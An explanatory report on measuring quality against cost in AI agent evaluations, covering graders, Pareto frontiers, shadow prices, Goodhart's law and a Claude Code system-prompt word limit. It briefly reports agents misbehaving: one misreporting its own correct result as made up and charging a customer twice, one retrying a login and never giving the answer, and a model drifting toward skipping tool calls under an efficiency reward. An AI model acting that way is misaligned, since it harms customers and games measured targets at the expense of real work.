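# Efficiency and quality in agent evaluation: measuring the trade-off instead of setting fixed limits

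## What is traded off when an AI agent is tested?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. One agent might look up a customer's account, take a payment and write back to the customer; another might read through a code base, edit a few files and run the tests. Companies test agents before relying on them, and a useful test has to measure both quality and efficiency. Quality is how well the agent did the task. Efficiency is how few resources the task took, including money, computing, waiting time and the attention of the person who reads the result. Higher quality often means lower efficiency, because an agent can do better work by searching longer or checking more, which uses more resources.

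### One task from start to finish

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen AI systems on 555 business tasks, such as refunds, bookings and payments. The paper describes one attempt in detail that is short enough to follow in full and illustrates most of the field's terms. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, sets out those terms.

A *task* is a single test with fixed inputs and stated criteria for success. In this example, a simulated customer wants to pay $15.50 by PayPal. The agent must call four tools in order: take the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points, and log the transaction. It must also tell the customer that the purchase earned 155 points, and the account must end with 155 points.

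A *trial* is one attempt at the task. Testers usually run several because a model's output varies between runs. In this trial, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models. On the first turn, all four tools worked and the agent correctly told the customer about the 155 points. The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly told the customer that its earlier result was made up, and on a later turn it ran the entire checkout again. The trial took four turns, ten tool calls and about 162 seconds.

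The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, including tool calls and intermediate results. The *outcome* is the state of the world when the trial ends, in this case two payments and a balance of 310 points.

A *grader* is a program, an AI model or a person that scores some aspect of the work. Programs checked the tool calls, their contents and their order, and all of these passed. An AI model read the agent's visible replies, found the sentence about 155 points, and passed them too. Only the program that compared the final balance with the expected one found the fault. The trial failed because the test required every check to pass.

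Each kind of grader has weaknesses. Code graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Model graders can assess open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human judgement. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

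A trial tests a *configuration*, which is one version of an agent with its model, instructions, tools and settings, so the model's name alone does not identify what was tested. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on a web-browsing benchmark. Two pairings of model and software differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

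### The usual measures

The simplest measure of quality is the share of trials that pass. When a task has several parts, evaluators can give partial credit, so a support agent that identifies the customer and the problem but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. For writing or research, a grader may score the result against a written rubric. With repeated trials, evaluators can choose between pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time, which matters a lot if customers will use it every day.

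The pass rate also depends on the choice of grader. Banerjee and colleagues graded the agent's replies in 6,432 trials. In 650 of them, the replies passed but the trial failed the test as a whole, as the double checkout did. A team that graded only the conversation would have counted all 650 as successes.

On the cost side, the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists the common measures: tokens, dollars per task, tool calls, retries, and latency, meaning the time to finish. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write text, and providers bill by them. In the simplest case the bill for a task is

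cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens).

For latency, the survey recommends reporting both the median and a tail figure such as the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of trials finish. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the total should also include the cost of failed calls and abandoned attempts, because the configuration produced them.

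Human time is harder to log and can easily be the larger cost. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied token use by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains. They say that the engineers' time cost more than the tokens and was missing from the data. The length of the final answer also affects human time, because someone has to read it.

### Why one measure of cost cannot stand in for another

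Suppose a provider charges these invented prices: $3 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.30 per million for input cached from an earlier step, and $15 per million for output. Run A works in many small steps and re-reads its context each time, using 20,000 tokens of fresh input, 280,000 of cached input and 4,000 of output. Run B reads 50,000 tokens of fresh input once, thinks at length and produces 20,000 tokens of output. A used 304,000 tokens and B only 70,000, but A cost about $0.20 and B $0.45. Which run finished first can't be determined from either the token counts or the costs, and B's answer may have been only two lines long despite its long thinking.

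Cutting the tokens an agent reads can raise the cost of running it. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran paired coding tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without software that compresses what the tools send back to the model. The most aggressive compressor removed 38.4% of the tool-output tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool output made up only about 3.3% of the cost, so the cut could have saved little more than 1%. The agent also sometimes took extra turns to recover or diagnose what the compressor had removed, which added to the cost because each turn sends the whole accumulated context to the model again.

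Studies differ on whether input or output tokens matter more to the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost in 2,700 coding runs with the model Kimi K3. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight other models on a benchmark of real software bugs and concluded that input drives the cost. These results need not conflict, because 96.3% of the input in Smékal's runs came from the cache at a discount. Smékal warns that the split depends on prices and caching as well as on the agent.

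Dollar figures show what the buyer pays, but they date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release, and a price cut like that can change how agents rank even when the agents themselves haven't changed. Token counts stay meaningful for longer, but the benchmark study *OfficePrism* (2026) cautions that each agent's software counts steps and tokens in its own units, so comparisons between different software packages are only indicative.

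Time is also a separate quantity. Two configurations can use the same number of tokens but take different amounts of time if one makes its calls one after another and the other makes them all at once. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had the shortest average model latency (5.86 seconds) but made the most tool calls per task (7.68), so a cap on tool calls would have restricted the fastest system most.

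The length of an answer indicates very little about its cost, because many current models write long reasoning that the user never sees. Across the runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), this hidden reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of generated-token cost. Instructing a model to answer briefly saves the reader time, which may be reason enough to do it, but it may barely reduce the cost.

### What extra spending buys

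Searching is the plainest case. An agent that opens the refund policy before replying can work from the policy and need not guess.

Checking seems to help too. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to analyze 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. Agents that explicitly verified a result, for instance by writing a test for it, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, and agents that repaired an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. These are correlations, and some of the gap probably reflects easier trials, because an agent that is already close to a solution has more to verify.

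Retries can raise an agent's score without any improvement in the agent. If one attempt passes with probability p and a second attempt is independent of the first, at least one of them passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.84 for p = 0.6. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, and the agent needs some signal, such as a failed test or a compiler error, to know that it should try again. The gain can still be large enough to mislead. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed on a set of 164 short programming problems that calling a model several times could beat elaborate agent designs at much lower cost. The paper concluded that every agent evaluation should control for cost, since a higher score may reflect only extra attempts.

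Higher spending often does not improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues had each model try each problem four times and ranked the four runs by token cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. The models also could not reliably detect when a problem was beyond their ability. They generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of the eight models could solve than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens.

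Spending more may also gain nothing if the agent already solves its tasks. When Smékal raised the effort setting, which makes a model think and work more before it answers, the average cost per run rose from $0.117 to $0.561. On four of the five tasks, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs, so the extra effort had almost no failures to remove there.

Extra work can even make an agent fail a task it has already completed. The agent in the PayPal trial had met every requirement after four tool calls and would have passed if it had stopped there. Banerjee and colleagues describe another trial in which a customer wanted only the status of an order. The agent tried 18 times to log in with a PIN that the simulated customer had invented. It retrieved the right status during the trial but never told the customer, and it ran out of time after ten minutes.

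### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

So neither high nor low spending is good in itself, and comparing configurations requires a rule that does not assume in advance what quality is worth. Dominance is such a rule. One configuration *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* (or frontier) is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Five invented configurations illustrate this.

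| Configuration | Cost per task | Quality (out of 100) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $0.10 | 60 | Yes |
| Q | $0.50 | 70 | Yes |
| R | $0.80 | 90 | Yes |
| S | $1.20 | 88 | No: R dominates it |
| T | $2.00 | 92 | Yes |

S costs 40 cents more than R and scores two points lower, so a reason to prefer S would have to be something outside the table, such as speed. The rule does not rank the other four. T scores two points higher than R but costs two and a half times as much, so the choice between them depends on what two points are worth to the buyer. Being on the frontier also does not make an option adequate. P is there because nothing is cheaper, and its score of 60 may be too low for the job.

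The frontier also depends on which resource the evaluator counts. Thirteen of the systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested have a price, and only three of those are on the frontier for dollars: GPT-4.1 Nano ($2.14 for all 555 tasks, 64.32% passed), GPT-5.6 Luna ($4.77, 80.72%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash ($16.12, 83.60%). Claude Opus 5 is not on it because it cost more than Gemini 3.8 Flash ($191.00) and passed fewer tasks (82.70%). For tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only system on the frontier, because it had both the highest pass rate and the lowest token count.

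Measured scores contain noise that the invented table leaves out. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two later rounds, but 30 tasks changed result between those rounds. Discarding S over a two-point gap like the one between R and S would therefore require a fair number of trials.

Some evaluators use a stricter standard for the frontier, comparing each configuration with mixtures of others as well. Kapoor and colleagues note that an operator can mix two agents by assigning tasks between them at random. Sending four tasks in seven to R and the other three to P costs $0.50 on average, the same as Q, but gives an average quality of about 77, compared with 70 for Q. Q stays on the frontier as defined here because no single configuration dominates it, but the case for including it is weaker than for its neighbours. However, under the mixture, three tasks in seven get work of P's standard.

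### Two ways to ask for good work without waste

One way to test whether an agent does good work without being wasteful is to set fixed limits, so that any result past a threshold counts as a failure. For example, Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent has graders for empathy and for whether the refund went through, but it also sets a maximum of ten turns. If every grader must pass, a trial that takes eleven turns fails even if the agent served the customer well.

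The same sample also lists turns, tool calls, tokens and latency as quantities to record without using them to pass or fail an agent. The other approach starts from records like these. The evaluator measures quality and cost for many configurations, finds the frontier, and only then picks a point on it. The evaluator can still set limits at that stage, as Jarmak would: a minimum pass rate, a maximum cost per task or a maximum latency, each chosen with the measured alternatives in view. In the table above, a limit of "at most $0.60 per task", set before any measurement, selects Q. An evaluator who had seen all five rows could still choose Q, but would know that another 30 cents per task buys 20 points.

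## Why does a fixed limit misstate a goal that comes in degrees?

People who ask for an efficient agent usually mean that fewer tool calls are better and that better work can justify more of them. They rarely mean that ten calls are fine and an eleventh is a failure. Evaluation software makes a fixed limit like this very easy to write, which probably explains much of its popularity.

### Limits in real evaluation software

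Vally, Microsoft's framework for testing agents, has five ready-made graders that compare a run's tokens, tool calls, turns, errors or running time with a maximum. The sample settings in Microsoft's *Graders* include 50,000 tokens, 20 tool calls, 10 turns and two minutes. The *Graders* page for waza, another Microsoft tool, shows one grader that checks for at most 15 tool calls, 50,000 tokens and 60 seconds. A waza task passes only when all its graders pass. Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* describes a similar check that returns only true or false. Its example applies a limit of four tool calls to a whole refund dataset, so any case added later gets the same limit. Anthropic's sample refund test has a fixed limit too, a maximum of ten turns.

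For a correct run with c tool calls and a limit of L, a pass/fail verdict implies the following value:

value = 1 if c ≤ L, and 0 if c > L.

The table compares this with two gentler rules. Vally's graders report a score as well as a verdict, and the score falls linearly from 1 at the limit to 0 at twice the limit. The rule in the last column subtracts 0.01 for every call.

| Tool calls in a correct run | Pass/fail, limit 10 | Vally's score, limit 10 | Price of 0.01 per call |
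|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

With a pass/fail limit of ten calls, a correct run that makes eleven gets no credit, while cutting the calls from ten to two doesn't improve the score. If each call instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, both changes affect the score in proportion to the number of calls added or removed.

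Vally's slope is an improvement, but it may not affect the final result. According to Microsoft's *Scoring*, Vally uses the graders' pass/fail verdicts unless the evaluator sets a threshold for the combined score. Suppose the evaluator sets that threshold at 0.7 and gives equal weight to a correctness grader and a ten-call limit. A correct run with 16 calls then scores (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 and passes, while one with 17 calls fails, so there is still a fixed cutoff, but at a higher number of calls. Evaluators who write their own graders may lose even the slope, since the sample tool-count grader in Microsoft's *Writing Custom Graders* scores 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside it.

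Some researchers who train agents by reward have replaced the cliff with a slope that starts at a different place for each task. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses this penalty for n tool calls:

penalty = −α × max(0, n − B) / B.

Here B is an allowance that depends on how many calls the task's reference solution makes, and α sets how steep the penalty is. In the paper's example, a task whose reference solution makes four calls has an allowance of six. The penalty grows gradually from the seventh call on, but using fewer than six calls still doesn't improve the score.

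### The price hidden in a limit

The simplest way to state a goal that comes in degrees is to maximise

quality − λ × cost.

The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for how much quality someone would give up to save one unit of a resource, such as a tool call. If λ is 0.01 per tool call, another call is worth making when it should raise quality by more than 0.01.

A limit also implies an unstated trade-off between quality and calls. If a limit stops an agent after eight calls when the ninth would have added 0.045 to quality, keeping the limit gives up 0.045 of quality to save one call. Economists call this figure the *shadow price* of the limit, and mathematicians call it the *Lagrange multiplier*. In general, it is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens.

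The University of Toronto's *Optimization with an equality constraint* illustrates this by maximizing x² when x must equal c. The best value is c² and the multiplier is 2c. At c = 3 the multiplier is 6, so raising c by 0.1 should gain about 0.6, and the exact gain is 0.61. The tutorial also describes a firm that must by law use equal amounts of two inputs, and an inspector who will overlook a small departure for a bribe. The multiplier is the largest bribe worth paying per unit of departure.

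An agent that uses several resources has a shadow price for each. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to search a network of linked facts, sets separate average budgets for tokens, latency and how much of the network the agent explores. It interprets each budget's multiplier as the accuracy that one more unit of that resource would add.

The trouble with giving every task the same limit becomes clear when it stands beside a shared budget. Suppose an evaluator has n tasks and a total budget B, and wants to

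maximise q₁(c₁) + … + qₙ(cₙ), subject to c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B,

where cᵢ is the spending on task i and qᵢ(cᵢ) is the quality that results. There is one constraint, so there is one multiplier λ. Subtracting λ times total spending splits the problem into n separate ones: on each task, choose the spending that maximises qᵢ(cᵢ) − λcᵢ, with the same λ everywhere. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a different cost, the number of questions that a model refuses although it could have answered them. A shared budget for such refusals is equivalent to a constant price on each one.

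Limiting each task separately is a different problem, because it has n constraints (c₁ ≤ L, c₂ ≤ L and so on), each with its own multiplier. The multiplier is zero on a task where the agent would gain nothing from a higher limit, and large on a task where the limit cuts off useful work.

### An easy task and a hard task

The table gives made-up figures for the average quality of an agent's work on two hypothetical tasks after different numbers of tool calls. The last two columns subtract 0.01 from that quality for each call.

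| Tool calls | Easy: quality | Hard: quality | Easy: quality minus price | Hard: quality minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.25 | **0.90** | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.83 | **0.56** |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

If the agent makes all eight calls allowed on each task, mean quality is (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725. With the per-call penalty instead, the best choices are four calls on the easy task and twelve on the hard one. The agent still averages eight calls per task, but mean quality rises to (0.94 + 0.68)/2 = 0.81. Moving four calls from the easy task to the hard one lowers quality by 0.01 on the easy task and raises it by 0.18 on the hard one.

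Suppose an extra call is justified only if it improves quality by some minimum amount. No single minimum could justify stopping at eight calls on both tasks. On the easy task, going from four calls to eight adds 0.0025 per call, so stopping at eight makes sense only if the minimum is 0.0025 or less. On the hard task, going from eight to twelve adds 0.045 per call, so stopping at eight makes sense only if the minimum is at least 0.045. The limit therefore implies a minimum at least 18 times as high on the hard task as on the easy one, and it's hard to imagine anyone choosing that on purpose.

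The penalty per call, by contrast, doesn't have to be exact. Any value from 0.005 to 0.02 leads to the same choice of four and twelve calls. A penalty of 0.03 leads to two and twelve, which averages seven calls and a quality of 0.79. That is still better quality than the limit of eight gives, with fewer calls.

An agent might also stop early on the easy task even without a penalty for each call. Under the limit of eight, stopping after four calls on that task would lower the mean to six calls per task, with a mean quality of 0.72. But the agent could not use the four saved calls on the hard task.

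Prices also leave a gap, since no price in this example gives an average of exactly six calls. The selection jumps from an average of five to an average of seven. Hugh Everett's 1963 paper *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* covers discrete choices like these. Its method may fail to find a solution for some problems, but any solution it finds is correct. An operator who needs an average of six could choose at random between the neighbouring options, and *UtilityBench* does the same to meet its budget exactly.

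### How much a common price gains in experiments

Two studies have tested the idea on real models, though with mathematics questions rather than agents using tools. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, had a model write 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to each question and took a majority vote. They measured accuracy at each number, found the penalty per answer that brought the average number of answers to a target, and trained a small program to predict the right number for a question from easily computed features, such as its length.

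On 200 competition problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.7% with two answers per question, no better than with one, because a vote can't choose between two different answers. Two answers per question is therefore a weak baseline, and randomly assigning the number of answers to each question is a fairer one. Random assignment scored 53.4% with an average of 2.98 answers per question, while the priced assignment scored 57.5% with an average of 2.73.

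The gain can be much larger when a question needs a minimum amount of work before any progress shows. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found an S-shaped relation between tokens and accuracy. Accuracy barely improves up to a threshold, then rises steeply, then levels off or even declines. If a question's threshold is 6,000 tokens and every question has a limit of 5,000, the model uses 5,000 tokens on that question and gains nothing. The same limit may let an easy question run well past the point where more tokens help.

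The method predicts each question's threshold and searches for the gain per token, λ, at which total demand for tokens equals the supply. Each question that receives tokens gets them until one more would add exactly λ. A question gets none if its best result would be worth less than λ times the tokens it uses. When tokens were scarce, the method reached up to three times the accuracy of dividing them equally.

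Part of such gains comes from skipping some questions entirely, which not everyone will like. Average accuracy rises, but a person with a hard question may get no attempt. An operator who owes every customer a serious attempt would have to add that requirement to the objective, because "quality minus λ times cost", averaged over tasks, does not guarantee one to any particular person.

### Meeting the count without saving anything

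So far, this report has used the number of tool calls as a proxy for cost, but agents can make very different numbers of calls to do the same work. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared three models on 151 tasks that all three solved. It counted both tool calls and rounds, where a round is one model turn and may contain several calls.

| Model | Mean tool calls | Mean rounds | Share of calls made in rounds with several calls |
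|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 14.68 | 15.81 | 2.8% |
| Terra | 18.14 | 9.66 | 57.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.38 | 13.60 | 15.8% |

By these averages, a limit of 16 tool calls would rule out Terra and admit the other two, and a limit of 12 rounds would do the reverse. Neither column shows how much money was spent.

Bundling several actions into one step often saves money and time. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) recommends issuing independent calls together, so that the model re-reads its context only once for the whole group. *CUA-Gym* (2026) found that agents can learn to bundle actions without an explicit reward for it. Its agents, which operate a computer's screen and keyboard, were trained under a fixed step limit. They went from about one action per step to between 1.4 and 1.9 by grouping predictable sequences, such as filling in a form. Runs became 33–45%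 shorter with no loss in task performance, which the paper counts as a real cut in cost and waiting time. The step limit helped in this case because each step added to both.

The same limit can also penalize the more efficient run. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of context and has to find a fact in one of ten files, each 20,000 tokens long. If it opens one file at a time and finds the fact in the third, the model reads 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 tokens over four turns, or 200,000 in total. If it requests all ten files at once, it needs only two turns but reads 20,000 and then 220,000 tokens, or 240,000 in total. A limit of three turns fails the first run, which reads fewer tokens, and passes the second. If the agent instead wrote a single script to print all ten files, it would make one tool call rather than ten, but the total would still be about 240,000 tokens.

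Whether an agent stays within a tool-call limit can even depend on which calls are counted. Pydantic's limit includes failed calls by default, which is reasonable because they also use time and tokens. But this means an agent that acts sensibly can exceed the limit because a tool is unreliable.

### Goodhart's law and the multitask model

The best-known description of this problem is *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975. Before anyone sets a limit, runs with fewer tool calls may well be cheaper. Once passing depends on the count, developers keep whichever prompts and models lower it, including those that do so by bundling calls or skipping checks, and the count becomes a worse guide to cost.

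This can happen without anyone cheating. Choosing the best-scoring of twenty configurations is enough to cause it. Training an agent on the score applies the same pressure more strongly, and writing the limit into the agent's instructions applies it even more directly.

Goodhart's law explains why the count stops tracking cost, but not why quality suffers. For that, economists have a more exact model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a building contractor who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor's pay is

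pay = a × measured timeliness + a fixed sum,

and that effort costs the contractor the same wherever it goes. If a is above zero, every hour moved from detail to speed raises the pay at no extra cost, so attention to detail falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job with no such attention is worthless to the owner, and it follows that the best value of a is zero. Under a fixed wage, the contractor still does a comfortable amount of work and is willing to divide it as the owner asks.

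That result is extreme because its assumption is extreme. The milder, general finding is that the harder the rest of a job is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured part should be. AI agents aren't paid, but selecting them by score plays a similar role. In agent testing, a program can measure cost almost perfectly, while graders catch only some aspects of quality. If a refund test checks only the agent's tone and whether the money arrived, a version of the agent that never opens the refund policy may look just as good as a careful one and cost less.

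Under the model, weights need as much care as limits, since the a in the pay formula is itself a weight. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making no tool calls at all partway through training. The paper's remedy sets a reference number of calls for each task before training and penalizes calls differently depending on whether the user selects low or high effort at run time. None of the three model sizes trained with this remedy collapsed in this way. At the efficient setting, the agents made roughly a quarter to a half as many calls on four benchmarks. Success held steady or rose for the largest and smallest models but fell for the middle one.

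### When the rules conflict

Anthropic's sample refund test sets a ten-turn maximum and requires the agent to explain the resolution clearly. Suppose a frustrated customer still doesn't understand the outcome at turn ten. The agent can stop there and fail on clarity, or explain again and exceed the turn limit. If every grader must pass, both runs get the same failing result, although almost any support manager would prefer the second.

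Waza's documentation has a similar combination for a programming task: at most 20 tool calls, at most 40,000 tokens, and an AI judge that checks security. Secure code written with 22 tool calls and insecure code written with 18 both fail. Adding more rules makes conflicts between them more likely without resolving them.

Anthropic notes that evaluators can also combine graders by weight, or mix weights with strict requirements. Weights resolve conflicts between graders, but they can do so badly when the graders are pass/fail limits. Vally weights all graders equally by default. With one grader for correctness, three for tokens, tool calls and time, and the 0.7 threshold from earlier, a wrong answer that stays within all three limits scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 and passes. A heavier weight on correctness fixes this, but to choose that weight, the evaluator has to decide how much efficiency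 a correct answer is worth. They might as well state that exchange rate openly.

Some requirements should stay strict regardless of cost. An evaluator may want an agent never to issue a refund to the wrong person, however much money a shortcut would save. The evaluator can apply such a requirement first, then trade quality against cost only among the runs that meet it.

### What pass or fail throws away

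Suppose developers reduce an agent's typical run from 30 tool calls to 12 and test it against a limit of ten. The pass rate stays at 0% despite the 18 fewer calls. Cutting two more calls then raises it to 100%. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the last small change produced all the improvement.

A fixed limit also makes trivial differences near it look important. Suppose five correct runs take 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11 calls. With a limit of ten, three pass and two fail. Vally would report a pass rate of 60% and a "flakiness" of 40%, even though the agent solved the task every time in about the same number of calls. Microsoft's guidance describes flakiness of 20–40% as unreliable and in need of work.

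The underlying measurements are usually still available. Vally's limit graders store the measured value next to the maximum, so an evaluator can recover the distance from the limit. The score also keeps some of that information, but only up to twice the limit. With a maximum of ten calls, runs of 21 and 200 calls both score 0.

### When a limit and a price agree

This criticism is much weaker when the tasks resemble one another. Suppose every task follows the same curve and each further call adds less than the one before. With a penalty of λ per call, the agent should stop when the next call would add less than λ. A limit set at that point produces the same behaviour, provided the agent uses its full allowance. If every task looked like the hard one in the example, a limit of 12 calls would match any λ between 0.005 and 0.045.

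The experiments by Zhai and colleagues support the same conclusion. They repeated their test on 200 grade-school problems that DeepSeek-V3 nearly always solved. With a target average of three answers per question, the priced assignment scored 96.5% against 95.2% for random assignment, a gain of 1.3 percentage points compared with 4.1 on the competition problems. But it used only 1.68 answers per question against 2.98, so the price mostly saved money on tasks where accuracy had little room to improve.

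An evaluator can also set a separate limit for each task. In the example, limits of four and twelve calls give exactly the same result as using a price, and Pydantic's software accepts limits for individual cases as well as for whole datasets. But the evaluator still has to measure the curves to choose those limits well, just as when choosing by price, and a single round number is attractive largely because it requires no measurement.

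Simplicity has value, and the economists Martin Weitzman and Louis Kaplow have given more general reasons why a limit or a plain rule can work better than a finer instrument. The waza documentation recommends its limits for the modest purpose of catching runaway agents that use too many tokens or tool calls. An evaluator can do this with a limit far above normal use. If good runs take about ten calls and the limit is 100, the limit almost never stops a good run, and its shadow price on those runs is zero.

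## What happened when limits and rules were written into agents' instructions?

Developers can set limits in graders and also in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions an agent's software sends to the model with every request. Anthropic added limits to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026 and later explained what went wrong.

### A word limit in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote much more than its predecessor, which made it better at hard problems but also used more output tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic tried to reduce the extra text through training, the system prompt, and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. One new line in the system prompt limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls. It also limited final responses to 100 words "unless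 the task requires more detail".

Anthropic tested the line for several weeks and saw no drop on any of the evaluations it ran, so it released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Later, while investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (a test called an *ablation*). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Anthropic had added the line to address Opus 4.7's habits, but it also affected people using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

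Anthropic says that the word limit hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the case does not show what the limit would have done by itself. An ablation measures what a line does while the rest of the prompt stays in place. Suppose an agent scores 80 with the old prompt, 80 with only a word limit added, 80 with only another line added, and 77 with both. Removing either line brings back the three points, so an ablation would attribute the whole drop to whichever line the tester removed. The tester would have to run all four versions to see that the lines do harm only together. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say how many trials it ran, so the size of the drop is also uncertain.

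User complaints don't settle the question either. Anthropic kept Claude Code's default effort setting lower from March 4 to April 7, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from March 26 to April 10. Both problems ended before the word limit was introduced, so the limit cannot explain complaints from March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who found brevity instructions still in the prompt after April 20 and got better work by using a script to counter them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed five problems at once, so the improvement is weak evidence about any one of them.

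### Why the exception did not prevent the harm

Anthropic has not explained this, but the wording suggests a reason. The exception applied only to final responses, not to the 25-word limit on text between tool calls. Agents often use that text to record what they have found and what they plan to do, and they can use these notes in later steps. If the limit removed useful notes, permission to write a longer final answer would come too late to help. But the models also reason in separate thinking text, which the line didn't mention, so it's unclear how much they lost.

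The exception also left the agent to decide when a task "requires more detail", and agents seem to follow conditional instructions less reliably than direct ones. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compared ways of wording the rules developers write for coding agents in project files. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, complied with 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of conditional ones. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference.

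A third possible reason is that an agent may not discover that a task needs more work. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested an efficiency instruction that defined the scope of a task, asked for the smallest sufficient change and told the agent when to stop. On clearly specified tasks, the instruction did no measurable harm and roughly halved one model's reasoning. On an ambiguously specified task, three of five runs with the instruction failed hidden tests, compared with none of five with the ordinary prompt. The agent had not opened a project file containing the missing requirements. Five runs are very few, but the result suggests that an exception for demanding tasks might fail because an agent that never opens the file has no reason to think the exception applies.

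### Why weeks of tests missed it

InfoQ attributes the failure to an evaluation suite that was too narrow and to staff using different builds of Claude Code from the public. The kind of task may also have mattered. When Willison (2026) asked in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* how the team tests changes to the system prompt, Cat Wu replied that they start by checking whether Claude can fix the problem when it has "a complete definition of a task" and the full codebase. Such tests would miss the failure that Weinberger and Hozez found, which appeared only when the definition was incomplete.

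A drop of 3% is also hard to see. Suppose an agent passes 80% of trials with one prompt and 77% with another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

trials of each prompt. Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number, but a few hundred trials could easily show no drop when there is one.

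Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce the quality of the agent's work.

### Removing most of the rules

Three months later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the company had instead removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

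One of the old rules told the agent to write no code comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. This was wrong for users who wanted more documentation and for complicated code that needed a longer explanation. Anthropic had accepted those errors because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. The new prompt tells the agent to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code.

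That rule had already changed several times. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 493 Claude Code releases sent to its model, and found five changes to the policy on comments. The strictest version, which banned comments unless the user asked for them, appeared in 186 releases.

In another example Wu gave Willison, the prompt used to tell the agent always to verify changes to the user interface. This is usually good advice, but it's wasteful when someone asks for a quick change to a few words on a page. Wu said the team had found several instructions that were right about 90% of the time but that the agent received every time. If ten rules applied to the same task and each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time.

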